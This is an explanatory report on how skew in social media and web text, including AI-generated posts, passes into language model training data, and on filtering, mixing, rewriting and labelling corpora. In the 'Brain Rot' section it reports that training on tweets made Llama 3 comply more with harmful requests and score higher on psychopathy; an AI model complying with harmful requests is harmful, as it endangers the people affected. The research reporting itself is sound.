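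Anonymity protects writers from punishment for unpopular opinions, but it also changes the bias in less obvious ways. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions over three years. They found that in online firestorms, which are sudden waves of public anger at a company or a person, people who commented under their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. They suggest that the aggressors see themselves as defending a social norm, so they have no reason to hide and may gain from being seen. Commenters chose whether to give their names, so the difference may partly reflect who chooses to do so, but it still counts against the idea that real names make people milder. Private messages also have an audience, even if it is only a friend the writer wants to amuse or keep.

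### Posts that no person wrote, or that somebody paid for

Some public text doesn't express anyone's belief. A paid endorsement reflects what an advertiser wanted to hear, and a bot (an account run by software) can post the same opinion all day. The University of Arizona's *A distorted mirror* warns that data from platforms may over-represent those who pay more or manipulate the system, and miss movements that grow offline. It doesn't estimate the size of either problem.

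AI-generated posts are easier to count, though detectors make mistakes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on human writing and the output of 12 language models, then ran it on about 2.4 million Medium articles, Quora answers and Reddit comments. They also measured how often it wrongly flagged human writing. The last column below corrects for those false alarms but optimistically assumes that the detector missed no AI text.

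| Platform | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged, end of period | False alarms on human text | Corrected estimate, end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.77% | 37.03% | 1.82% | 35.9% |
| Quora | 2.06% | 38.95% | 1.36% | 38.1% |
| Reddit | 1.31% | 2.45% | 1.70% | 0.8% |

The period ends in October 2024 for Medium and Quora and in July 2024 for Reddit. Nearly everything the detector flagged in January 2022 was probably a false alarm, and so was much of what it flagged on Reddit later. The rise on Medium and Quora is far too large for false alarms to explain.

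Newer figures come from Pangram, a company that sells AI-text detectors. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) covers 1,002,627 posts of more than 50 words that users of Pangram's browser extension scanned between April and July 2026. The software flagged 13.8% of them as AI-generated, and more than 40% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words. Pangram benefits if people worry about AI text, and its sample comes only from the feeds of people who installed its detector and agreed to share their data, so the LinkedIn figure needs independent confirmation. The figure for Reddit replies looks more solid. The software classified 98.1% of them as human, and the remaining 1.9% is close to what Sun and colleagues found for Reddit comments two years earlier with a different detector. For posts that start a Reddit thread, the AI-generated share was 11.6%.

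Sun and colleagues trained their detector partly on human posts that a model had polished, so it should also flag posts in which a model reworded a person's own argument. Such posts harm a record of beliefs much less than posts a program invented, but the polishing removes the writer's style, which may be one of the few clues to who is speaking.

On Medium, posts that looked human-written got more likes and comments on average, and the rate of AI text was highest among authors with 1,000 followers or fewer. Readers may therefore see less AI text than the table suggests. A crawler could collect more of it than readers see, since it can save articles that no one has read. Deduplication helps against older bots that repeat the same text exactly, but a language model can easily phrase one message in a thousand ways.

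### Surveys, newspapers and sites that reward correction

One objection is that every record of opinion distorts. A survey's results depend on who agrees to answer. In Milli and colleagues' sample, 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national election survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. People may also give researchers answers that make them look good. What people say they want is biased too. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets participants said they wanted, it was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side.

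Still, a survey has the advantage over posts that it asks each person once, which sets $r$ to 1 among those who answer, and researchers can adjust for groups that answered too rarely. Newspapers have no such adjustment, and they also sell attention and prefer the unusual. At their best, though, they check claims before publishing them and print corrections afterwards.

Some public sites have rules that help correct errors. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors should cite a published source for claims that others might challenge, and anyone can remove a claim that lacks one. On Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, readers can vote on answers and edit them, and wrong code usually fails when somebody runs it. On X, volunteers can attach explanations to misleading posts through Community Notes, and a note appears to everyone only if people who have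 usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful. X and Stack Exchange are commercial, so a site can make money and still reward accuracy.

Some experiments support changing the rewards. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, ranking posts for accuracy improved participants' factual judgments compared with both random and engagement-based ranking. A "bridging" algorithm, which favors posts that draw agreement across political divides, sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer together. But in the norm-learning studies, a bridging algorithm also led participants to underestimate how common some kinds of moral and emotional posts were, so hiding conflict can mislead people about it, as promoting it can.

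Rules that reward correction work well for claims that other people can check, but they do little for opinions or private experience. The woman's reasons for wanting cars out of the centre, for example, don't belong in a Wikipedia article unless a newspaper has reported them. A corpus made only from sites with these rules would be more factually reliable but would contain very little of what ordinary people think.

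### Which statements suffer most

The distortion is probably worst in angry posts about politics, especially those that express moral outrage. In Milli and colleagues' audit, ranking had its largest effect on the anger in political tweets. Likes also seem to encourage outrage more than other kinds of negative post. When Brady and colleagues repeated their analysis for negative tweets in general, likes had a smaller effect in the political group and no detectable effect in the other. The amount of outrage also varied by subject. In the tweets they used to build their classifier, 52% of those about Kavanaugh expressed outrage, compared with 20% of those about the United Airlines passenger, even though both stories had caused a public uproar.

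Claims about what other people think deserve even less trust. Someone who writes that the whole town is furious has usually formed that impression from the posts of a busy minority, so the claim presents a distorted picture as an observation. The number of posts that repeat a piece of fake news is a similarly bad guide to how many people believe it, if 0.1% of users do most of the sharing. People who write about their careers on LinkedIn do so where employers can read it, and they increasingly use AI models to help write the posts.

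Dull, specific statements, such as how to bleed a radiator or when the market closes, are at the other end. They earn few likes, and a reader could check them. No study here measured these directly, so the reason to trust them is that people gain nothing obvious by getting them wrong. Even a campaigner's posts can contain both kinds. The woman's count of 900 cars an hour is probably close to what she saw, though she may have picked a busy hour. Her remark that everyone she meets supports the closure is better evidence of whom she meets than of how much support the closure has.

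## What training on platform text does to a model

The last step of the distortion argument is that a model trained on skewed posts becomes skewed itself. It might copy the posts' tone and opinions, or get worse at subjects that hardly any tweets cover, such as school science. Xing and colleagues looked for both effects in their "Brain Rot" experiment, released in October 2025, which they now describe as a pilot study.

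### Further training on popular tweets

The researchers started with four models that were already trained as assistants and whose parameters anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and three of Alibaba's Qwen models with 7 billion, 4 billion and 500 million. They trained each model further on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter posts, going through the posts three times. They then briefly trained the models on 5,000 example answers so that the models would still respond to test questions in the usual format.

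The researchers defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes, while control posts had over 100 tokens and at most 500 of these reactions. Under the content definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts, labelling conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about holidays as junk. Its labels matched those of human raters 76% of the time. The junk and control sets had the same number of tokens, so the amount of training can't explain a difference between models trained on them.

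The table shows the results for Llama 3 under the engagement definition. The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a school-level test, and the model had to reason in writing before it answered. The long-text tasks involve finding information in about 4,000 tokens of text. GPT-4o rated how far the model complied with harmful requests, so a higher score is worse. The psychopathy score comes from a test in which the model chooses what to do in everyday scenarios.

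| Text used for further training | Science questions (% right) | Long-text tasks (% right) | Risk on harmful requests | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
| Control posts only | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| Junk only | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
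| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 | not given |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 | not given |

(These are the paper's full results. Its summary table differs slightly for the mixtures, and its abstract puts the control score on science questions at 74.9%.)

Reasoning scores fell as the share of junk rose, and the model trained only on junk scored 14.9 points lower than the one trained only on control posts. The other models lost less on the same questions. The smallest Qwen lost 6.7 points, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 4.5, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, which is also the newest, lost 3.9. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 lost about 5 points on science questions when it answered without written reasoning, but Xing and colleagues compared it only with the original model and not with one trained on control posts, so some of that loss may come from the extra training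 itself.

Junk defined by content did much less damage. Llama 3 scored 67.7% on the science questions after training on this junk alone, and 76.6% after training on the matching control posts. With a fifth of the junk replaced by control posts, it scored 77.6%, no worse than with control posts alone.

The personality result is the most alarming and the least solid, and it comes mostly from Llama 3. That model's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts alone. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 1.1 after junk and 0.3 after control posts. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, both kinds of post lowered the score, from 21.5 to 2.1 after junk and 0.8 after control posts. The smallest Qwen scored higher after junk (12.2) than after control posts (4.4).

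### What went wrong, and how much came back

The junk-trained model got science questions wrong mostly because it stopped reasoning before it answered. In one count, it got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong and gave no reasoning in about three quarters of those. The shortness of the posts doesn't seem to fully explain this, since a model trained on posts selected only for shortness got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning in 30% of those. Selecting posts only for popularity lowered scores on these questions by 16.6 points, compared with 10 points for selecting only for length, though length mattered more for the long-text tasks.

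It is unclear why popularity would matter. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the control posts contained more duplicates than the popular short posts. The popular posts were angrier and more negative, and Xing and colleagues list tone as a possible cause without claiming to have shown it. The control posts are also unusual, since only 1.3% of the tweets in the collection had more than 100 tokens. Ordinary English of that length takes about 400 characters, more than Twitter allowed most users for most of its history, so many of these posts were probably full of links, hashtags and usernames.

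The comparison with random posts avoids that problem, and random posts are closer to what a crawler would collect. Training on them hurt the model's performance on the long-text tasks. On the science questions, however, they did no more harm than ordinary web pages: the model scored 66.8% after training on random posts and 66.6% after training on web pages. Some of the apparent damage from Twitter therefore comes from training a finished assistant on raw text of any kind.

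Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the Llama model that had trained on pure junk. Prompting it to criticise and revise its own answers made them worse. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini helped, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original did. Retraining it on 50,000 example answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, helped only partly. The model still scored 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below it on long-text tasks. Retraining on ordinary web pages helped less.

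They conclude that the damage persists, which is true of the repairs they tried. But matching the original model is a demanding standard, since the model trained on control posts also scored 5 points below it on science questions. The repairs were also small. Olmo 3's example answers fill about 3 gigabytes, perhaps a hundred times as much text as the largest repair set. Even the first 5,000 examples narrowed the gap between the junk and control models on the long-text tasks from 51 points to 19, although the gap on science questions grew slightly.

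### A narrow stream and a mixed corpus

The experiment is good evidence about what happens when a company keeps training a finished assistant on posts from its own platform. It is much weaker evidence about the usual case, in which posts are a small part of a pretraining corpus. Xing and colleagues say they did not set out to simulate that case.

The two cases differ in what else the model trains on. If every training example is a short tweet, every update pushes the model towards short, abrupt text. In a mixed corpus, the next example might be a chemistry textbook, which pushes the other way. The experiment's results support this explanation. With 20% junk, Llama 3 did almost exactly as well as with none, and 20% is more than the 17% that Xing and colleagues calculate for all social and user-generated text in The Pile.

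The order of training also matters. Developers normally pretrain a model on web text and then teach it to be a helpful assistant, but here the posts came after that teaching and partly undid it. Llama 3's risk score on harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 83.8 even after training on control posts that GPT-4o-mini had judged to be thoughtful and accurate.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, also made a large difference. With a rate ten times lower, the model trained on pure junk scored 87.6% on the long-text tasks instead of 71%, and the control model scored 91.9%. With a rate ten times higher, even the control model fell to 40.3%. The amount of damage therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the data, and no single figure from this experiment applies to another model.

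### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Measuring what a minority of bad text does in a mixed corpus requires pretraining models with and without it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, plus enough 4chan text to make up 0 to 25% of the total. The mixtures ranged from 20 to 26 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

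As the distortion argument predicts, the base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan rose, up to 20%. But the ranking reversed when Li and colleagues applied several common methods for reducing toxicity. The table shows toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts that mention minority groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean corpus | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
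| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal numbers while it writes, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with true and false sentences. Here the shift is away from toxic text. The difficulty is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

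$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here each $v$ is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means a concept's direction does not overlap with any other, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as another concept's direction. For example, if a model's direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with its direction for religion, steering the model away from toxicity also disrupts harmless text about religion.

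Their explanation is that a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity along a direction that overlaps with the directions for other concepts. They first tested this on a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, its directions overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank as the researchers added examples. They could not measure overlap directly in the larger models, so they checked how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the models' internal activations. Training on 4chan text improved detection by only about one percentage point on average, but it increased the number of components from which classifiers could detect toxicity very well. That increase matters for steering because steering used only the best 30 of 384 components.

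Strong steering raised the 4chan model's average penalty on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. This is a large loss of fluency, and it makes the model's toxicity score of 2.6 less impressive. Weak steering is the better tradeoff. With weak steering, the 4chan model had both less toxicity and a lower penalty (16.3 and 2.65) than the clean model had with strong steering (19.8 and 2.88). The benefit began to shrink once 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues say that 10% suits only their small models and that other developers would need to find their own figure.

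This result is a serious problem for the simple version of the distortion argument, because the skew passed into the base model and then made the treated model better. However, the gain from training on example answers was small, and the toxicity scores came from a single automated rater. The result may also not extend from abuse to falsehood, because a confident myth can look exactly like a correct statement, while abusive posts are easy to tell apart from other text. Li and colleagues leave open whether other unwanted traits behave like toxicity.

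### American English as the default

Researchers can't retrain commercial models, but they can compare public corpora with what models write. Spelling is a convenient case because it is easy to count and doesn't require agreement on which version is true. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, collected 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining corpora. The share of American spellings ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a corpus of books. For vocabulary, where the two varieties use different words for the same thing, the American share was between 61% and 75%. American forms were also the majority in all 21 public post-training datasets they checked, with an overall share of 76%.

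They then gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. The British version was harder for all ten models to predict, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. Five of these were base models, so the gap exists before post-training. In each family the gap was larger in the post-trained version. The post-training data may be the reason, though the comparison can't prove it.

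The preference also appears in what assistants write. Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models everyday and encyclopedic questions, then used a program to classify each answer as American or British based on how often its short phrases appear in American and British books. The program classified about 93% of news articles correctly. When the models were asked simply for English, it classified 66 to 79% of their answers as American. This held for models from China, France and the United Arab Emirates, and for one from a British company. On encyclopedic questions, asking for British English lowered the share of American answers from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o, but only from 74% to 70% for the British company's small model.

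So a model may be fully able to produce a minority form and still not use it unless the context calls for it, which fits the earlier account of how models infer who is writing. The skew here exists because Americans write a great deal of the English on the web, not because of ranking or outrage. Their usage becomes the default, even for readers in Lagos and Leeds.

All of this evidence is correlational, since Nayeem and Rafiei did not train models on different mixes of text. Still, the training text is probably the best explanation for why a base model predicts the spelling "color". The role of training text is much less clear for political answers, because developers have reasons to influence them and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

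### Political leaning in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three families of open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used two language models to label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned either way. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in Olmo 3's pretraining data and 2.55 to 1 in The Pile, which Pythia trained on. The ratio was much higher in Olmo 3's post-training data, at 6.28 to 1 for the example answers, although these contained fewer political documents.

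These ratios don't measure how far a corpus misrepresents public opinion. If the public leaned one way, a corpus with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents would misrepresent it, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue that balance should be the goal. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

To compare text with output, the researchers scored both on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For the text, they calculated

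$$S_{\text{pol}} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where $S$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $O$ the number that oppose it. For the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each model answered each statement 2,160 times, because its answer can change with the wording of the question. The scores for text and model were strongly correlated, with an average of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. For Olmo 3 the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model, so the pattern does not start with post-training.

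That sounds like strong evidence that models absorb the politics of their corpora, but it rests on eight data points per model, and the corpora are nearly identical in this respect. Their scores correlate with each other at 0.96 on average. Olmo 3 would therefore probably match The Pile about as well as it matches its own corpus, even though The Pile is not what it trained on. To show that a model takes its views from its own training text, researchers need corpora that disagree. The one model that differed noticeably from the others was Pythia, which slightly favoured restricting migration, and its correlation with its own corpus was only 0.66 and not statistically significant. (Pythia also gave many unusable answers, so this is weak evidence in either direction.)

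Other comparisons have similar limits. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares eight models' positions on US Supreme Court cases with the views in public corpora. Only two models, both from the Olmo family, had trained on the exact corpus used for the comparison, so the rest were compared with a similar one. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) found that older models differed considerably in their politics. It suggests that models trained mainly on books were less liberal than models trained on the web, but adds that human feedback may explain some of the difference.

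Controlled training experiments are better evidence because the researchers choose the training text, so the pretraining experiments in the study of state media are stronger evidence than its comparison of countries. The controlled results on platform text so far cover reasoning, safety and toxicity. They do not show how far a model's opinions would move if, as in the invented town, 40% of the people wrote 73% of the posts. A model that matches frequencies would presumably lean towards the opinions in that 73%, at least until post-training taught it to present both sides.

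### When the posts come from other models

A growing share of platform text comes from language models, so models may get worse by training on each other's output, a problem researchers call model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes two stages, based on work by Shumailov and colleagues. Early on, a model loses the rare parts of the original data. Later, its output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

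A small calculation shows why rare things go first. Suppose that one passage in 1,000 mentions a shopkeeper who changed his mind about the closed town centre. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new passages, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the shopkeeper is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If that happens, no later model can learn about him, because no text about him remains. If each model writes the whole corpus for the next one, he has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. A statement that appears in half of the passages is not at risk of disappearing this way. Collapse would therefore affect individual writers with something unusual to report long before it affected common knowledge.

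The calculation assumes that developers throw away the old text every time, which they have no reason to do. If they keep the human passages and add the generated ones, the shopkeeper stays in the corpus, but his share of it shrinks. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that adding synthetic text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, limits how far models can drift. It also cites experiments that confirm this for language and image models.

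*Context Collapse* also describes a harsher theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. If a fixed share of a corpus contains the same systematic error, collecting more of the same mixture won't average the error away, so the model eventually stops improving, though it could still be very good by then. The Reddit cards made up far more than 0.1% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, and the developers added them to improve the model.

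The kind of synthetic text probably matters at least as much as the amount. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes rephrased web pages from model-written textbooks and varies how much of each is mixed with ordinary web text. It also trains each model on synthetic text only once, which is closer to what developers do than training a chain of models only on each other's output. A rephrased page still has a human source, so its facts can be as varied as the original's. The same is true of a LinkedIn post that a person wrote and a model polished. A post that a model generated from a one-line prompt adds only what the model had already learned, plus its mistakes.

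Developers choose and check their own synthetic documents, but the AI-generated posts in a web crawl are unlabeled. Filtering them out depends on detectors that miss some AI text and flag some human text, and a filter that wrongly removes unusual human writing would cause some of the loss it was meant to prevent. Keeping old text is more dependable. Common Crawl's older snapshots contain many years of web text from before chatbots were common, but they don't cover anything that happened later, so developers have to use the current web for recent events.

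## Selecting, rewriting and labelling text for accuracy

Once developers have collected a web page, they can leave it out of the corpus, include more or less text from similar sources, have a model rewrite the page, or label it with its source. Most experiments on these four kinds of curation measure reasoning and knowledge of school subjects. Very few measure whether a model repeats misconceptions, and the usual methods don't select text for accuracy.

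### How a quality classifier works

No team can read billions of pages, so developers usually leave the filtering to a quality classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) explains how one works. A developer collects a reference set, a fairly small group of documents that seem good, and takes a sample of ordinary pages from the web crawl. Software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier gives every page in the crawl a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the page is to come from the reference set. The developer decides what share of the crawl to keep, say 10%, and uses a sample of scores to find the cutoff for the top 10%.

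Developers choose different reference sets. Meta used Wikipedia for its first Llama model. The reference set for DCLM, an influential corpus from 2024, combined model-written answers with answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Reddit users therefore helped determine which pages from other sites entered DCLM. *MiniCPM4* (2025) used school materials and model-written textbooks among its good examples, and raw text from various sources as bad ones.

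FineWeb-Edu, another corpus from 2024, uses a grader instead of a reference set. A large Llama model scored 410,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate those scores. The developers kept pages that scored at least 3. SK Telecom trained its classifier in a similar way for its 2026 model, using a scale from 0 to 4. It set a separate cutoff for each subject and lowered it in fields with a lot of rare knowledge.

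### What a high score means

If a classifier of the first kind is as good as it can be, the score of a document $x$ is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability of such a document in the reference set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ its probability in the crawl. A kind of page that is three times as common in the reference set as in the crawl scores 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Truth affects the score only if true pages happen to be more common in the reference set. A clear, well-organised article about how knuckle-cracking causes arthritis could therefore score higher than a rambling forum comment that gets the medicine right.

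Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found a similar weakness in the grading method in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They told a model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three educational classifiers then scored both versions. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and with a cutoff of 3, roughly 5 to 7% of the pages passed only after the rewriting. The woman's traffic count would be more likely to enter a corpus filtered this way if it appeared in an encyclopaedic paragraph than in a chatty blog post.

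Some of that increase may be deserved, since a tidier page can be easier to learn from, and the rewriting must have changed the content of some pages by mistake. But the large model that taught the classifiers also seems to have been generous. When students graded 100 of the pages by the same criteria, their scores were 0.77 points lower on average. (The researchers had picked pages on which the rewriting changed the score most, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.)

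Filtering can improve a model even if the filter measures quality crudely. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with varying strictness. With most sets of reference documents, stricter filtering gave better scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Yet the most strictly filtered text often made models worse at predicting the reference documents, so the gains can't have come from imitating those documents closely. A possible reason is that the formula gives a page a high score partly for being unlike the rest of the web, much of which is junk.

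In another test, they treated the best 20% of the crawl as a new, much larger reference set and used it to select a top 1%. A model trained on this 1% got 53.8% of the science questions right, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set. They conclude that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text. But both models trained on filtered web pages, so the result doesn't show that a filtered crawl would beat an equally large library of carefully edited books.

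Style alone seems to be a poor basis for selection. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which selecting pages for their writing style made text easier to predict but improved test scores little more than random selection did. In another, a learned weighting of several aspects of quality gave the most weight to educational value. The classifiers' preference for Wikipedia's style may therefore be a side effect that adds little to the gains.

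### How much filtering helps

Some of the largest reported gains come from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC line, which combines the scores of several classifiers and adds rewritten text. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares models of 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the model trained on Nemotron-CC's high-quality part scored 5.6 points higher than one trained on DCLM. The average gain over all tests was 3.1 points. Another 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 70.3% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size and training length. This comparison is weaker evidence, because Nemotron-CC supplied less than half of the tokens.

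The full Nemotron-CC corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens did only about as well as DCLM in the shorter test, but it has four times as many unique tokens of real web text. That may make it the better choice for a long training run, even though its average quality is slightly lower.

A newer version, Nemotron-CC v2.1, is the largest single source of English web text for the model that SK Telecom released in 2026. That model has 688 billion parameters and was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens. Its predecessor was trained on about 10 trillion, but the new model scores more than 30 points higher on some benchmarks. SK Telecom attributes part of the gain to its data processing. The company also changed the model's design and added a large amount of software and tool-use data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from filtering.

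Developers can also filter individual lines. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a model labelled the low-quality lines in a sample of web pages, and a smaller classifier learned to find such lines in the rest. Small GPT-2-type models trained on the filtered text scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, with up to 25% less training text. The researchers had not yet compared this with removing lines at random, which would show how much the labels mattered.

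MMLU and ARC-Easy mostly test knowledge, with some reasoning, and HellaSwag tests common sense. A model could improve on all three and still say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a popular misconception.

### Whose writing filters exclude

Critics object that quality filters remove people as well as junk. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that classifiers may remove good text written in dialect, in colloquial language or in the language of a particular social group. The scoring formula explains how this could happen. Suppose that one reference document in 1,000 is in a certain dialect, compared with one web page in 100. If the dialect is all that the classifier has to go on, every page in it scores

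$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01} \approx 0.09$$

however accurate or well argued the page is. Filters against toxic language, like the one in Dolma, can add to the problem.

Other evidence supports the criticism indirectly. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted pages into 26 subjects and found that rewriting raised the average score in every one, so ordinary web style lowers a page's score whatever its subject. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also rated science far above many other subjects. A strict cutoff also leaves little to train on in languages with less text on the web. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) kept the best 10% of web text in several languages, and had to repeat the Arabic text ten times to have enough for a model of 1 billion parameters.

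However, a reference set can include informal writing. Ordinary people explain things casually on the forum Explain Like I'm Five, so a classifier trained on their answers should be less likely to penalise a conversational style than one trained on Wikipedia. SK Telecom's separate cutoffs mean that a page about fishing isn't held to the same standard as a physics lecture. Filtering also raises test scores, so its defenders could argue that speakers of every dialect get a more knowledgeable model.

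That last argument would be stronger if the tests included questions in dialect. A model might well get better at exam English while getting worse at understanding how some of its users write, and MMLU wouldn't detect the decline. Filters probably exclude some good informal writing, but the amount depends on the reference set and the cutoff. None of these studies counts the excluded writers. The experiment on writing style at least suggests that developers could accept a wider range of styles without losing much.

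### Changing the mixture of sources

Besides filtering out pages, developers can set how much the model trains on each kind of page, which is called mixing. They divide the corpus by source or subject, give each group a weight, and draw training text in proportion to those weights. For example, to raise the share of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in Dolma from 0.14% to 1% without enlarging the corpus, a developer would have to include each article about seven times.

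Finding good weights usually means choosing a target, such as a low prediction penalty on certain texts, and searching for the mixture that comes closest. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, point out that this requires predefined categories, which are often very coarse, and that a lower penalty does not always improve test scores. They also note that a quality filter changes the mixture without anyone choosing the new weights. For example, if science pages pass the filter more often than cooking pages, the model will train on relatively more science.

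Mixing could make a model more truthful by giving more weight to sources that correct a myth. Suppose that, in the invented corpus with 70 passages that blame arthritis on knuckle-cracking and 30 that don't, 10 of the 30 come from an encyclopaedia. If a developer includes the encyclopaedia seven times, the correct passages increase to 90, or 56% of the total. But if the encyclopaedia contained the myth, including it seven times would multiply the error. Someone therefore has to know which sources are reliable on which subjects, and they can't learn this by searching for the lowest penalty.

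### Rewriting documents

For rewriting, a developer has a model rewrite a page, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and adds the new version to the corpus alongside the original or in its place. This can recover useful information from a badly written page. It also exposes a model trained on the corpus to the same facts in several wordings, which helped the *Hubble* models answer questions about people.

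Rewritten text alone can train a model nearly as well as a mix of rewritten and original text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares 7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 140 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC. The model trained only on rewritten text averaged 60.6% over ten tests, and the one trained on good original pages plus question-and-answer rewrites averaged 61.3%. The difference was larger on MMLU, where they scored 55.4% and 58.6%. The two training sets also used different styles of rewriting, so the original pages may not explain the whole difference.

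Neither average measures what rewriting does to false statements. An instruction to preserve the information also preserves the errors, so a page that says knuckle-cracking causes arthritis will still say so in calmer, tidier prose. It may then pass a quality filter that would have rejected the original. According to Joshi and colleagues, models can infer from style what kind of author is writing. Rewriting could make this harder by making a conspiracy site and a medical journal both read like Wikipedia. A developer could instead ask the rewriter to check and correct each claim, but then the new text would only be as accurate as the rewriter.

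### Labelling documents with their source

Labels could give back the clue about the author that rewriting removes, and they don't require developers to delete anything. Gao and colleagues' method, which they call Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown or MeCo, has two phases:

1. For the first 90% of pretraining, each document begins with the domain name of its web address, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model sees the label but gets no penalty for failing to predict it.
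2. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the documents have no labels, so the model gets used to working without them.

The cooldown is essential, because a model that trained on labelled text throughout averaged 50.3% when used without labels, worse than a model that had never seen any. The table compares MeCo with three alternatives. All the models have 1.6 billion parameters and no post-training. The training text came from DCLM, so it had already passed one quality filter.

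| Training text | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens | 36.1 | 35.2 | 55.7 |
| 160 billion tokens, from the top 70% by quality score | 37.2 | 37.8 | 56.0 |
| 240 billion tokens | 37.1 | 37.8 | 56.7 |
| 160 billion tokens with source labels (MeCo) | 36.3 | 38.5 | 56.7 |

On average, the labelled model matched one trained on 50% more text, which is the basis for the claim that MeCo needs 33% less data. Models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters also improved, as did models trained on two other corpora.

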